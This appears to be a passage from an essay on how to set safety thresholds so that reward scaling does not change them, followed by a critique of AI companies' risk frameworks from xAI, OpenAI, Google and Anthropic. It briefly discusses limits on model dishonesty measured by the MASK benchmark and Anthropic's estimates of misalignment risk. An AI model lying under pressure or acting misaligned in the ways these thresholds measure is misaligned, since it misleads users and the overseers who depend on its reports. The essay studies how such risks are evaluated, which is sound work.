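People find it hard to judge very small probabilities, so it can help to split the question in two. Suppose a regulator judges the candidate as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the worst of the four policies and a 90% chance of the best. She also judges that worst policy as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the fire and a 90% chance of the best policy. Multiplying the two 10% chances gives the candidate's 1%. This relies on the independence condition, which people's choices often violate. In the Allais paradox, for example, many people reverse their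 preference between two gambles when the experimenter removes the same chance of a prize from both. If a regulator gives 1% by the two-step method and 3% when asked directly, the guarantee should state the range or use the more cautious figure.

Some people would not accept any chance of a catastrophe, however small, in exchange for an ordinary benefit. This violates the continuity condition, so no finite return such as −900 can represent their preferences, and no probability of catastrophe makes them indifferent between taking the gamble and refusing it. They can still set a limit on the probability of the catastrophe and choose among the policies that meet that limit.

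If the bad outcome is a particular run rather than a policy, moving reward between possible next states can change that run's return. The designer therefore has to either use a reward that represents preferences between whole runs or define the bad outcome as a policy that reliably causes the catastrophe.

### Five criteria rewritten

| Common form | Repaired form | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
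| At least 90% of the best return | At least as good as a 90% chance of the best policy and a 10% chance of shutdown | returns of the best policy and of shutdown |
| Regret of at most 10 | Gives up at most 25% of the best policy's lead over present practice | returns of the best policy and of present practice |
| Return of at least 50 | At least as good as a coin toss between the best policy and the worst of the four | a gamble or outcome that people consider barely acceptable |
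| Return minus λ × penalty, with λ = 1 | The same formula, with λ set so that 40 broken items cancel the gain from present practice to the best policy | how much damage people would accept for that gain |
| Average normalised score of at least 0.7 | At least as good as a named system on every task | that system's score on every task, with its margin of error |

The repaired criterion can give a different result from the original. If the best policy has a return of 100 and the candidate has a return of 90, the candidate passes the original criterion. The repaired criterion compares the candidate with a gamble that has a 90% chance of the best policy and a 10% chance of shutdown. If shutdown has a return of 50, the gamble is worth 95 and the candidate fails. If shutdown has a return of 0, the gamble is worth 90 and the candidate just passes. "At least 90% of the best return" doesn't specify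 whether the designer meant to measure returns from zero or from the return of shutdown, so someone has to decide before rewriting it.

If the minimum return is defined as the value of the coin toss, the designer doesn't have to convert it when the returns are shifted. The coin toss is worth 50 with the original returns and −30 after subtracting 80 from each, which is the converted threshold calculated earlier for that shift. A designer who prefers not to use a gamble can define the minimum by a specific outcome instead, such as a parcel that arrives an hour late.

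The penalty weight now follows from a formula,

λ = [J(best) − J(present practice)]/40,

if each unit of penalty is one broken item. This gives λ = 1 with the original returns, 0.1 when the returns are divided by ten and 10 when they are multiplied by ten. The candidate then has the highest score in all three versions, whereas a constant λ of 1 selected three different policies. If an engineer counts the damage in pairs of broken items, the 40 becomes 20 and λ doubles, so the trade-off stays the same.

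Requiring the policy to match a named system on every task avoids weighing tasks against each other, but the policy then fails if it falls short on even one task. A designer who needs an average can weight each task by the value of moving from its low reference to its high one. In the benchmark example, agent Y overtook agent X when the high reference on the second task rose from 10 to 20. If value is proportional to the raw score, reaching 20 is worth twice as much as reaching 10, so that task's weight should double. X then totals 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5 and Y totals 0.9 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.4, the same as with the original reference. Someone has to estimate these values, whereas using an unweighted average amounts to assuming they are equal.

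### Stakes and unknown extremes

Naming the bad outcomes in a normalised criterion shows how much is at stake, which answers the objection that normalised criteria hide this. A program that formats documents and an insulin pump can both have a normalised regret of 10%, but for the program this is equivalent to a 10% chance of the worst possible layout, and for the pump it is equivalent to a 10% chance of a fatal dose.

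To compare the two systems, the designer must use the same bad outcome for both. If people judge the worst layout to be as bad as a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal dose, the formatter's regret is equivalent to a one-in-ten-million chance of a fatal dose. Normalising conceals the stakes when each system is measured against its own worst case and the designer publishes only the percentage.

The gamble form works even if nobody knows the worst policy or the worst outcome, because the bad outcome only has to be worse than the best policy. Designers do have to estimate how bad that outcome is, and they should avoid exaggerating it, because that makes any given limit easier to meet. If they set the fire at −1,900 instead of −900, the candidate's equivalent chance of a fire falls from 1% to 0.5%.

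The best policy may also be unknown, but overestimating its return is safe. If designers estimate the best return at 110 instead of 100, the candidate's equivalent chance of the worst of the four policies rises from 10% to 20/110, or 18%. They can therefore use any proven upper limit on the best return, though this rejects some policies that are good enough.

### Event rates in company frameworks

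An invariant criterion can also be far too lenient. "Every policy passes" is invariant, and so is "no worse than the worst policy". Some safety thresholds that AI companies publish have the same weakness.

In its August risk management framework, the AI company xAI (2025) made deployment of a model conditional on limits to two event rates. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on a biology and chemistry test, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether models lie under pressure. Neither rate depends on the zero or unit of a reward function. But if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one answer. A model could also be dishonest in 49% of the MASK tests and still meet the limit.

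The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls these thresholds "near-meaningless" as evidence of safety. It also criticises how xAI applied the MASK limit to Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. xAI wrote that the model's results raised no serious concerns because it did not expect the model to be widely used as a general assistant, but the limit makes no exception for coding models. Although the limit was too lenient, its clear number let outsiders see that xAI was adding a condition.

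xAI's later framework (2026) gives no such rates in its section on accepting risk. Instead, the company reviews risk tiers, adds safety margins and makes an overall judgement. This approach can draw on more evidence than two benchmark rates, but it is harder for an outsider to check.

Event limits also need an agreed definition of harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. xAI's 2025 framework concentrated on events that involve weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure and cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 75 people and did little damage would meet OpenAI's threshold but not xAI's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning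 and leaves statutory definitions to separate documents.

Deaths and dollars have natural zeros, so none of these definitions is arbitrary in the way a reward's zero is. But a claim such as "the probability of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000" could be true under one company's definition and false under another's. A company can reduce the effect of any single cut-off by setting limits at several levels, such as incidents that kill at least 1, 50 and 1,000 people.

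### Baselines and verbal risk levels

Other thresholds compare a model with a reference, which is the first of the four forms. One of OpenAI's risk tiers for biological and chemical weapons applies when a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year keeps the standard from loosening as public tools improve, but OpenAI doesn't define how much assistance is "meaningful".

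Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm through their models. This wording doesn't specify whether "significantly" refers to a ratio or a difference. A rise from one in a million to three in a million triples the probability but adds only two in a million. Both comparisons are meaningful because probabilities have a natural zero, so the developer should say which one it will limit.

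Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when it judges whether some remaining misuse risks are acceptable, so its reference point moves as those models change. If similar models with few safeguards are already available, releasing another probably adds little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but small additions can accumulate. If each of ten successive releases adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk from everything already public, the total rises by one percentage point even though every release met a limit of 0.1. Anthropic commits to acknowledging significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is small. It also requires its board and its oversight trust to approve decisions in which the comparison with other developers plays a major role.

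Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more precise. One way to meet it is for AI progress to run at twice the rate expected without significant AI contributions, and twice the fastest sustained rate seen without them, if automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic defines doubling the rate as making two years' progress in one. If effective computing power would otherwise grow ninefold a year, doubling the rate means it grows about 81-fold in a year.

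This definition works on any scale that ranks capabilities correctly. Suppose a benchmark score would rise from 50 to 60 in one baseline year and to 66 after two. A model that goes from 50 to 66 in one year meets the condition, although its gain of 16 points is only 1.6 times the first baseline year's 10. Stretching or compressing parts of the scale could change the 1.6, but not whether the model meets the condition. Applying the definition requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI, which gets harder the longer AI has been helping.

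Many conclusions about risk use words instead of numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that one kind of severe misalignment is "very unlikely" and that expected harm from another is "low". The first claim is about a probability, so it only needs a number. The second also needs a unit of harm. Anthropic could supply both by comparing the expected harm to a gamble, for example by saying that it is no worse than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an incident that kills 50 people.

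Verbal risk levels allow comparisons over time. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers can tell that the estimated risk went up, but not by how much.

More exact wording doesn't make up for weak evidence. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support the claim that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.
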